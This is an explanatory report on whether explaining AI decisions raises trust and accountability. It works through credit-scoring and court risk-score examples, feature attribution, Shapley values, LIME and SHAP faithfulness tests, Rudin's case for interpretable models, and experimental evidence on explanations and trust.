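# Whether explaining AI decisions raises trust and accountability, in narrow domains and in open-ended systems

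## What do explanation, trust and accountability mean here, and what makes a domain narrow?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to give people the reasons behind an AI system's outputs, such as why a program scored a borrower as risky, marked a scan as suspicious or rated a defendant as likely to reoffend. Many such systems have too many parts for anyone to read the reasons off directly, so researchers build separate methods to supply them. Interest grew after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme in 2016 to develop models that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Supporters expect explanations to make people trust a system more and to make somebody answer for what it does. Atf and Lewis (2025) call the first belief common and test it in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*

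In this report, an explanation is a statement to a person about why a system produced a particular output. It may be a set of weights, a note on what would have changed the result, or a few sentences of plain language. It may accurately describe how the system produced the output or only sound plausible.

Suppose a bank runs loan applications through a scoring model. The model rates one applicant a high default risk, and the loan officer refuses her. She wants to know whether somebody made a mistake, such as listing another person's debt on her file. If the file is right, she wants to know what to change before she applies again. The loan officer has forty more files to review this week, so an explanation is useful to him if it helps him notice wrong scores. The financial regulator wants to know whether the bank lends lawfully. For that, it needs to compare thousands of decisions, not just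 examine this one, and to know the bank's reasons for choosing this model and these inputs.

The stakes also differ from person to person. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses credit scoring as an example: the loan officer risks a default, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. A model that catches nearly every bad loan by rejecting many good ones could therefore suit the officer but fail the applicant.

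### Trust, and whether the system deserves it

AI researchers still cite a definition of trust from older engineering research on autopilots and plant controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They borrow from psychology a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. This separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of using the machine or following its advice. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a loan officer may distrust a score but follow it because his manager insists.

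Too much trust and too little both do damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. They also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with differences in capability, and to attach to particular functions and moments. Calibration alone is not enough, because the loan officer's general confidence in the score may perfectly match its average accuracy while he has no idea which of today's files it has got wrong.

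Jacovi and Miller distinguish trust, which belongs to the person, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system. They tie both to a "contract", meaning something specific that the person expects the system to do. For example, a scoring model might be able to rank applicants by their risk of default but fail to treat two ethnic groups alike. It would then be trustworthy only for the first contract, so asking whether someone trusts the model makes sense only if the contract is specified. Jacovi and Miller consider trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

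Researchers can test for warranted trust under that causal definition by measuring people's trust, changing how well the system works (for instance, by handicapping it), and measuring again. If trust changes with performance, at least part of it was warranted. Otherwise, it came from something else, such as an attractive screen design, and an explanation could have the same effect. The definition also means that people's trust in a good system can be unwarranted, if they trust it for a reason unrelated to its quality. This causes no problem until the system gets worse and they fail to notice.

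So a rise in trust ratings is not necessarily an improvement. According to Jacovi and Miller, one purpose of explanations is to lower people's trust in a model when the model is bad. They also object to experiments that ask whether people trust a model on a trivial task. They argue that when participants have nothing to lose, their answers measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

Explanations are only one source of warranted trust. People can also trust a system because they have watched it perform or seen test results on cases like their own, much as patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. On Jacovi and Miller's account, trust based on a system's reasoning requires a person to understand how the system actually reached its output and to find that this matches their prior idea of sound reasoning on the task. An experienced credit officer has such an idea, but a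 first-time borrower may follow every branch of a small decision tree and still be unable to say whether it is a sensible way to lend money.

### Reliance

Questionnaires cannot show whether people follow a system at the right times. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured this directly and kept 22 of 729 results. One reason they set trust ratings aside is that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. The review uses Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Overreliance is following incorrect advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

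Suppose the officer alone would judge 70 of 100 loan files correctly, and the score is right on 80. Both are right on 60 files and both are wrong on 10. Only the score is right on 20, and only the officer is right on the other 10. If the officer ignores the score, he makes 70 correct decisions, and if he always follows it, he makes 80. If he can tell which of them is right whenever they disagree, he makes 90.

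Final accuracy would rank these three officers correctly but would not show why they differ, so Schemmer and colleagues look at the files on which the officer's first answer and the score disagree. On 20 files the officer started wrong and the score was right, and the share of these on which he switches to the score is his relative AI reliance. On 10 files he started right and the score was wrong, and the share of these on which he keeps his own answer is his relative self-reliance. The officer who always follows the score gets 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second. Ten of the 22 studies take this approach. Another ten use an older count that treats every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, including the 10 files on which the officer would have made the same mistake unaided. Findings that explanations raised or lowered overreliance are therefore not directly comparable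 between the two groups.

### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Because accountability is a relationship rather than a state of mind, a user questionnaire can't show whether it exists. Bovens was writing about European Union officials and agencies, and later writers applied the model to companies and software.

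In the loan case, the actor is the bank, and the forum might be the regulator, a court or an ombudsman. The consequence might be a fine, an order to reconsider the application, or bad publicity. Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition, since some would settle for reporting, debate and judgement. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. Transparency alone does not meet his definition, because a bank can publish everything about its model without any particular body having to examine it.

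Under this model, an explanation of a single output supplies only the account, and usually only half of it. "Your income is too low for this amount" explains a refusal but doesn't justify the income threshold. That justification has to come from the people who chose the threshold or chose to let a model learn one.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes the AI system itself as a possible actor, an agent that a forum might question and sanction, but in the mechanism he proposes, the forum questions a party responsible for the AI. *Follow the Norm* (2026) is firmer, stating that AI systems are not persons with moral standing and that human-like design encourages users to treat them as if they were. The second view fits Bovens's model better, because a fine matters to a bank but not to a scoring model, even if the model can produce sentences about itself.

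It is often hard to find the right person to hold to account, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In a bank's lending decision, a credit bureau supplied the data, a vendor trained the model, a risk committee set the cut-off and an officer issued the decision, and each can blame the others. Courts and regulators often hold the whole organisation to account instead. The bank also faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, because the forums it answers to ask for different information and judge by different criteria.

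Whether the applicant is herself a forum depends on how one reads Bovens. On a strict reading she is not, because she never delegated anything to the bank's model and cannot punish the bank, so she has to find a forum that will take up her case. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, read him more broadly and treat affected people as forums once they make explicit demands of an identifiable institution. On either reading, she needs something specific to complain about, which an explanation may give her.

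### What makes a domain narrow

A use of AI is narrow when its inputs are fixed, its possible outputs are few, somebody can later check whether the output was right, and both the decision and the decision-maker are identifiable. The technology itself need not be simple. A neural network that reads chest scans for one disease is still in a narrow domain even if nobody can follow its internal workings. Credit scoring and court risk scores are also narrow uses, while chatbots and agents (systems that carry out long chains of actions on a user's behalf) generally are not. A general language model doing a narrow job is a mixed case that is easy to overlook.

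| | Credit-scoring model | Language model that screens loan applications | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Fixed fields on a form | The form, perhaps with letters and other free text | Any request, plus whatever turns up along the way |
| Outputs | A score, or approve and refuse | Approve or refuse, with written reasons | Text, code, messages, purchases |
| Checkable outcome | Repayment, for loans that the bank grants | The same | Often no agreed standard |
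| Decision | One per application | One per application | Many small steps |
| Decision-maker | The lender | The lender, using another company's model | Unclear between user, deployer and developer |

When the inputs are fixed and the outputs are few, an explanation can refer to a known set of possible reasons and a known alternative result. Without a checkable outcome, nobody could tell which advice was wrong, so the calculation with the 100 loan files would be impossible. An affected person needs a definite decision to appeal against, and accountability in Bovens's model requires an actor.

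Even lending meets these conditions imperfectly. The bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid the money, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and the language model in the middle column is also partly narrow. Its job involves a clear decision and a clear decision-maker, but its input is looser, and its written explanation reads well whether or not it reports how the model reached its answer.

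Trust and accountability both get harder to establish towards the right of the table. Jacovi and Miller insist that the contract be explicit, and an explicit contract is far easier to write for "predict default among applicants like these" than for "help with whatever I ask". Lee and See observed that trust guides people most when a system is too complex to understand fully and the situation is too unpredictable for fixed procedures. If this carries over from autopilots to agents, people will rely most on trust where they are least able to check whether that trust is justified. For accountability, *Follow the Norm* describes a tension between software that is not a person and users who treat it as one, and predicts that this tension will grow as systems shift from passive classifiers to autonomous actors.

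### Two chains

For an explanation to produce deserved trust, it has to help a person understand the output, and that understanding has to lead to appropriate reliance. Either step can fail. The loan officer may misread the explanation, or he may understand it well and still be unable to tell from it whether this score is wrong.

The hope that explanations will increase accountability depends on another chain, in which an explanation leads to a challenge and the challenge leads to correction or sanction. Kun divides this process into stages: a forum requests an account, the responsible party responds, the two sides debate, the forum judges and sanctions, and the developers update the system. He assigns a probability to each transition but doesn't estimate any of them. He considers sanction essential, writing that "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He also notes that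 work on accountable AI concentrates on the request and the response and often leaves out the debate. The literature on explanations stops at roughly the same point.

In real disputes, some challenges get further along this chain than others. Pi and colleagues analysed 43 cases in which people made concrete demands of an institution over its use of AI. British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-level exams, which brought a correction for everyone it had affected. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI did not comply with fines under EU data protection law. Regulators had reached a judgement and announced the sanction, but they had little means of enforcing it against a company with no establishment or assets in the EU. Across the collection, institutions resisted by denying responsibility, defending the algorithm, making partial concessions and delaying.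 Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their collection cannot show how often ordinary complaints succeed.

An explanation can also serve one chain and be useless for the other. Suppose the applicant learns from it that an unpaid debt counted against her, and the debt is not hers. She has grounds for a complaint, but the loan officer, who can't tell whose debt it is, has learned nothing about when to overrule the score.

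## How is a single decision explained, and is the explanation true to the system?

Suppose the bank uses a scorecard that a loan officer could work out on paper. Every applicant starts with 20 points, and the bank approves anyone who reaches 60:

score = 20 + 10 × income (in tens of thousands) − 5 × open debts + 2 × years in job

The applicant earns 40,000, has three open debts and has spent two years in her job. She scores 20 + 40 − 15 + 4 = 49, so the bank refuses her.

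A feature attribution explains this result by giving each input a share of responsibility for it. The shares depend on a comparison, because 40,000 is a low income only next to a higher one. Suppose the bank compares her with a reference applicant who earns 50,000, has two debts and has spent five years in his job. He scores 70, 21 points more than she does. Her lower income accounts for 10 of those points, her shorter time in the job for 6 and her extra debt for 5. The shares add up exactly to the gap, and income is the main reason in this comparison.

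The bank would also approve the other two reference applicants in this table, and each of them produces a different main reason:

| Reference applicant | Score | Income | Debts | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, two debts, five years | 70 | −10 | −5 | −6 |
| 45,000, no debts, four years | 73 | −5 | −15 | −4 |
| 42,000, one debt, ten years | 77 | −2 | −10 | −16 |

Every row is a faithful explanation of the same 49 points. The leading reason also changes with the comparison in real credit models, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows using different sets of records from applicants who passed. A bank that tells the applicant "the main reason was your income" has therefore chosen a comparison that she can't see.

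None of these rankings shows her how to get the loan. In the first row, time in the job matters more than debts, but she would need another five and a half years in the job to reach 60. Closing all three debts would take her to 64, and earning 11,000 more would take her to exactly 60. Statements like these are called counterfactual explanations, because each describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. A decision usually has several. For example, closing two debts would take her only to 59, but earning 1,000 more as well would be enough. Debts and income have no common unit, so no calculation settles which change is smallest. Somebody at the bank has to choose which one to tell her about, and a good choice depends on facts outside the file, such as whether she could get extra shifts.

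The loan officer can't judge from a counterfactual whether 5 points per debt is sensible, and neither kind of explanation shows whether the bank refuses one group of people more often than another.

### Shapley values

The scorecard is easy to explain because each input adds or subtracts its points regardless of the others. A refusal is harder to explain if the bank refuses only people who have both low income and high debts. We can start from a reference applicant who has neither problem and change one input at a time until he matches the refused applicant. If we lower his income first, the decision changes only when we raise his debts, so the debts seem fully responsible. If we raise his debts first, the income seems fully responsible.

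The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. For a model with n inputs, the share of input j is:

φ_j = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{j} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of them that leaves out j. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference. The bracket on the right is the change in that average when j joins S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

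A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. Low income or high debts alone gives 0, and both together give 1. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so low income's share is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5. High debts get 0.5 by the same calculation.

Fixing either input would get the applicant the loan, but she could easily take this attribution to mean that improving her income would solve half of her problem. If the bank instead refused anyone with a low income or high debts, each problem alone would give 1, and both together would still give 1. The share of income would be ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1), which is 0.5 again. The bank would still refuse her and the attribution would be identical, but she would have to fix both inputs to get the loan.

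Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of this kind of ambiguity in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They take all the functions that the model might be and keep those that give the applicant the same prediction, then narrow this set to those that also give her the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the narrower set is less complex, which means roughly that its functions are less able to fit random noise. By this standard, they prove that Shapley explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general, and that counterfactual explanations are uninformative about differentiable (smooth) functions.

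Explanations can become informative if the recipient knows something else about the model, such as that it is a shallow decision tree, or that a small change in its inputs can never cause a large jump in its output. The developer can also certify that an explanation holds for a whole range of inputs around the applicant's. Günther and colleagues call current explanations of single decisions "meaningless" for purposes such as auditing and regulation when they come without this kind of assurance. That seems right for an auditor who wants to know how the model works, but it is too strong for the applicant who only needs to learn that somebody else's debt on her file counted against her.

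### Explaining a model that nobody can read

Not all banks use scorecards that fit on one line. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the scorecard into a probability, has been the default in regulated retail lending since the 1990s. The main alternatives are gradient-boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees and have no table of points that a bank could show a regulator. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes XGBoost, a popular program of this type, as one of the best performers in credit scoring and notes that researchers increasingly pair it with SHAP, an explanation method.

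In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) distinguishes post-hoc methods, which developers apply to a model after training it, from intrinsic methods, which use models designed to be understandable. The best-known post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, feed the model altered inputs and record its outputs, so they need no access to its internal parts.

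LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and runs each one through the bank's model. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. They work like a scorecard that approximates the bank's model for applicants similar to this one.

SHAP estimates Shapley values. Calculating them exactly requires every possible group of inputs, which is 128 groups for seven inputs and more than a million for 20. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) therefore calculated exact values for court data with seven inputs but used 3,000 samples to estimate them for loan data with 20.

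The choice of altered inputs can make both methods less faithful. Take the rule that refuses people with low income and high debts, and an applicant whose income is far below the limit and whose debts are far above it. If LIME makes only small changes to her file, the model refuses every copy, and LIME gives both inputs a weight of zero. With larger changes, the model approves some copies and both inputs get some weight, but the explanation then describes the model's decisions about people who are less like her. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME the least stable of three attribution methods and suggests that its sensitivity to the size of these changes is the likely cause.

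SHAP has a similar difficulty with inputs outside the group S, because it has to substitute values for them. Suppose that a model uses only debts, and that half the people in the bank's records have high debts and live in one postcode, while the other half have low debts and live in another. One version of SHAP, which Günther and colleagues call observational, fills in a missing input with values typical of people who share the applicant's known inputs. The applicant's postcode then reveals her debts, so the postcode gets a share of 0.25 in the decision even though the model never uses it.

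The interventional version fills in values from the whole population, whatever the postcode. The postcode now correctly gets zero. But to calculate this, SHAP has to run the model on people with high debts who live in the low-debt postcode, and no such people exist. The training data contains no cases like that, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME and SHAP both query models on unrealistic inputs. It also cites earlier work in which SHAP's ranking of the inputs shifted when the researchers grouped ages into bands, even when they left the trained model unchanged.

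In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh et al. observe that explanation models tend to be less accurate near the boundary between approval and refusal. A loan officer would most want an explanation in these close cases.

A faithful explanation can also confuse people. A model that reads scans might use the brightness of the background to correct the brightness of a suspicious spot. An attribution method would correctly highlight the background because the model uses it, even though it has nothing to do with the disease. A doctor who sees this could reasonably conclude that the model is broken. Afroogh and colleagues list this as one way attributions mislead users, although the explanation here is true to the model and the misunderstanding is about the world.

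Such explanations can also be made to mislead on purpose.

### Tests of faithfulness

Complex models usually have no known correct explanation to compare with, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images and highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The researchers deliberately damaged the model and checked whether the maps changed.

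One test replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. The other shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. That network memorised the wrong labels with more than 95 per cent accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. A faithful explanation should change a great deal in both tests.

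Plain gradients, which measure how much the output reacts to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. After much of the network was randomised, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, so someone judging them by eye would have accepted them, but the underlying values no longer matched the original ones on which pixels counted for or against the answer.

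The test behind these failures is disputed. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Yona and colleagues object that the results depend on the choice of images. They built a revised test from pictures that combine several objects, and Guided Backpropagation passed it. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because an explanation can change with the model's weights and still describe them wrongly.

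Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods with one another. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled two explanations that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy made refusal of a loan more or less likely.

The researchers then applied six methods to several models and datasets. The court data covered 4,937 defendants with ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank high the inputs that the other ranked low. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, which have more inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top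 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. On the loan scorecard, LIME in its basic form would recover the points themselves, which are 10 per 10,000 of income, −5 per debt and 2 per year in the job, so debts outrank years in the job. SHAP with the first reference applicant gives −10 for income, −5 for debts and −6 for years in the job, so years in the job outrank debts. The rankings differ because LIME measures how the score responds to one more unit, while SHAP measures how far the applicant falls short of the reference applicant. LIME's ranking also depends on the units used. If the bank records income in thousands, LIME's weight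 for it drops from 10 to 1, and income goes from first place to last.

It is harder to excuse explanations that disagree about whether bankruptcy helps or hurts, and practitioners have no settled way to resolve such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. Those who preferred one explanation often cited the theory behind the method or how recently it was published, and about a third of the reasons were that the result matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition can hide a bad model, because an accurate explanation of a model that relies on something absurd should look absurd. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, comes from only 14 practitioners.

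*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree on the reasons for a decision. The bank would then not have to choose between two lists of reasons. Agreement would not show that the reasons are true, since both methods could be wrong.

Recent tests on data in tables have had mixed results. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked whether explanations behave as they should across many similarly accurate models. SHAP and LIME failed its main faithfulness test 6 per cent of the time on Californian housing data. On wine data, whose 11 chemical measurements overlap heavily, SHAP failed it 26 per cent of the time and LIME 20 per cent. Both methods did far better than random attributions on both datasets. They did worse on a test of whether attributions respond in proportion, failing it 33 to 70 per cent of the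 time.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics* compared cases in which several models agreed on the right answer with cases in which they agreed on a wrong one. On one measure, explanations tended to be less faithful when the models were wrong, especially those from LIME, but a second measure showed hardly any difference. If the first result holds more widely, a loan officer who uses explanations to catch bad scores will get the least reliable explanations for those scores.

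### The case for models that explain themselves

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions use interpretable models, which people can read directly, instead of black box models that have to be explained afterwards. For data in tables, an interpretable model could be a scorecard or a short list of rules. She uses "black box" both for models too complicated to follow and for models whose owners keep them secret.

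Cynthia Rudin's central argument is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and nobody would then need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin's argument works well against explanations that try to copy the whole model, but less well against a single counterfactual, which doesn't. If the bank tells the applicant that closing three debts would have got her the loan, anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the file and running it again. Günther and colleagues support Rudin with a stronger argument. They grant that an explanation can be correct about one applicant, but show that it may still reveal almost nothing about a complex model.

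An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race as an input, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a linear model that uses race could match COMPAS closely even if COMPAS never uses it. She argues that an open model would show whether COMPAS depends on race and that the linear model can't, but she doesn't claim that COMPAS is fair.

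Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves. She suspects that many don't know this, and an open model would let them see what was missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error on their forms, and an error is hard to notice when nobody can see how it affects the score.

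As an alternative, Rudin offers a model learned by a program called CORELS from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. She reports that these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. A defendant can check the rules against their own record in a minute and dispute any fact that is wrong.

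Cynthia Rudin proposes a legal ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would let companies sell black boxes but require the companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version of the ban, under which the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely or never qualify.

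An interpretable model does not remove every problem with explanations. The loan scorecard is fully open, and the main reason for refusing the applicant still depended on the choice of reference. But she could see the formula, try any change and ignore the bank's ranking of reasons. She could also ask why a debt lowers the score by 5 points, which she wouldn't know to ask if the formula were hidden.

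### Accuracy, cost and trade secrets

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. A real trade-off would matter, because bad predictions also harm people. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from models the team could read, because these revealed errors in the data.

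Krishna and colleagues trained their models for a different purpose, but the results are a useful check on this. On the court data, where the models predicted the COMPAS rating, logistic regression and a neural network both reached 84 per cent accuracy, and the two tree-based models reached 82 and 83. On the German loan data, logistic regression reached 74 per cent, the neural network 70, boosted trees 69 and a random forest 75. The loan test set contained only 200 applicants, so a difference of one percentage point is two people.

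*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, gives a reason to expect such ties. If chance plays a large part in whether somebody is rearrested or repays a loan, no model can be very close to perfect, and many different models will be about equally accurate. With so many, some are likely to be simple. This argument is about noisy outcomes and does not automatically extend to tasks such as reading scans, where deep learning has brought large gains. Rudin believes researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but a readable image model is much harder to define than a readable scorecard.

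Newer comparisons mostly support her on tables of data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe work by Kruschel and colleagues on generalised additive models as strong evidence against the trade-off. These models draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results. A bank could then subtract more points for the third debt than for the first, and the loan officer could still read the effect of debts off a single graph. However, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on datasets where the effect of each input depends heavily on several others. The rule about low income combined with high debts is a small example of this.

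Lenders also have options between an open scorecard and a black box. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested boosted trees with a constraint on direction, so that, for example, the predicted risk of default could never fall when debts rose. He measured the resulting loss in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. Across five public credit datasets the loss ranged from almost nothing to 2.9 per cent, and on large datasets it was typically below 0.2 per cent. A constrained model still contains hundreds of trees, so the applicant can't read it, but she does know that closing a debt will never count against her. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* describes another compromise, in which the bank keeps the logistic scorecard and adds selected effects taken from the trees.

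Interpretable models can be expensive to build, as Rudin admits. Programs like CORELS look for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Finding the best model is hard because the number of possible rule lists is enormous, although CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which optimise for small models took significantly longer to train. On yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently the best and the features of a dataset gave little guidance on which to choose, so a bank would have to try several. Rudin's answer is that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model does in a high-stakes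 decision. This is easier to accept for parole than for small consumer loans, and she concedes that many organisations have nobody with the right training.

She sees no technical solution to the objection about trade secrets. A company that charges for each COMPAS score could not charge for three short rules. Judging from the documentation, she thinks COMPAS itself would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the only obstacle in this case is secrecy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and she acknowledges that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from useful work. Some worry that people would game an open score, but she replies that a well-designed score rewards only real improvements. That is true if the applicant pays off her debts, but not if the applicant moves them into her brother's name and the bank can't tell.

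Other defenders of post-hoc methods think Rudin gives up on them too early. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of single decisions can reveal details that a summary of the whole model hides, and recommends testing and refining them as scientists do with other imperfect instruments. This is reasonable for a developer looking for faults, who loses an afternoon to a misleading explanation but may find a serious error through a good one. But the refused applicant gets one explanation, usually has no access to the model, and can't run the tests that would show whether the explanation is true.

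## Do people say they trust a system more when it explains itself?

On average, people say they trust a system slightly more when it explains itself. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 on explainability and trust, kept 90 of the 1,305 results and pooled their statistics. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.174 to 0.218.

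If all 90 studies had compared people who saw an explanation with an equal number who didn't, a correlation of 0.196 would mean that a random person from the first group trusted the system more than a random person from the second about 61 per cent of the time. The figure would be 50 per cent if the groups didn't differ. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 4 per cent, which makes the relationship look smaller than it is.

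Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in the body of the paper. "Weak" fits their own scale, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3. They also give a second version of the result, 0.194 with a slightly different interval, but the difference is unimportant. A bigger problem is that it is unclear how 30 of the 90 studies produced a correlation. Atf and Lewis describe these studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, although their rules excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics.

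The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. I-squared, the estimated share of that variation due to real differences rather than sampling error, was 78 per cent. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report (a tau-squared of 0.009), the correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. The narrow interval around 0.196 shows only how precisely they estimated the average. A bank that adds explanations to its loan decisions might gain no trust or a good deal more than average.

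A correlation between how well people think a system explains itself and how much they trust it also doesn't show that explanations cause trust. Suppose a bank asks its customers how well its loan app explains decisions and how much they trust it. People who got their loan the same day will probably rate both highly, and people whom the bank refused may rate both poorly. The two ratings would then correlate even if nobody had read an explanation. To test for a causal effect, researchers have to decide at random who gets an explanation.

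### Experiments that add an explanation

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested this in an online course where students graded one another's essays. A statistical procedure adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Some of the 103 students saw only their final grade. Others also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third group got the description plus every individual grade and how the procedure had changed it. Kizilcec measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6 and counted students as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than 2 points higher than their classmates did.

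| Information given | Trust, grade as expected | Trust, disappointed students |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and description of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, description and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Across all students, the amount of information had no detectable effect. Among the disappointed ones, trust was 0.70 points higher with the short description, but adding the individual grades eliminated the gain. The extra detail may have confused these students or drawn their attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the grades they resented. Kizilcec had heard of a similar case in a university class, where students calmed down when the instructor promised to correct for harsh markers, then got upset again when they saw the original and corrected numbers.

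The gap between satisfied and disappointed students closed in the second row partly because satisfied students averaged 0.48 points lower than in the first. With about 17 students per cell, that drop may be due to chance, and so may some of the 0.70. The combined effect of grade and information was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but not by enough for a designer to determine how much detail is right.

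*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how making an algorithm accessible and explaining its decisions affect trust, using invented cases about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision did more for trust than making the algorithm accessible, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official. However, the effects were not robust across the two cases.

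Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed: explanations raised trust again, but this time access to the algorithm mattered too. Access could reassure people who would never read the code themselves, if they expect that someone else will.

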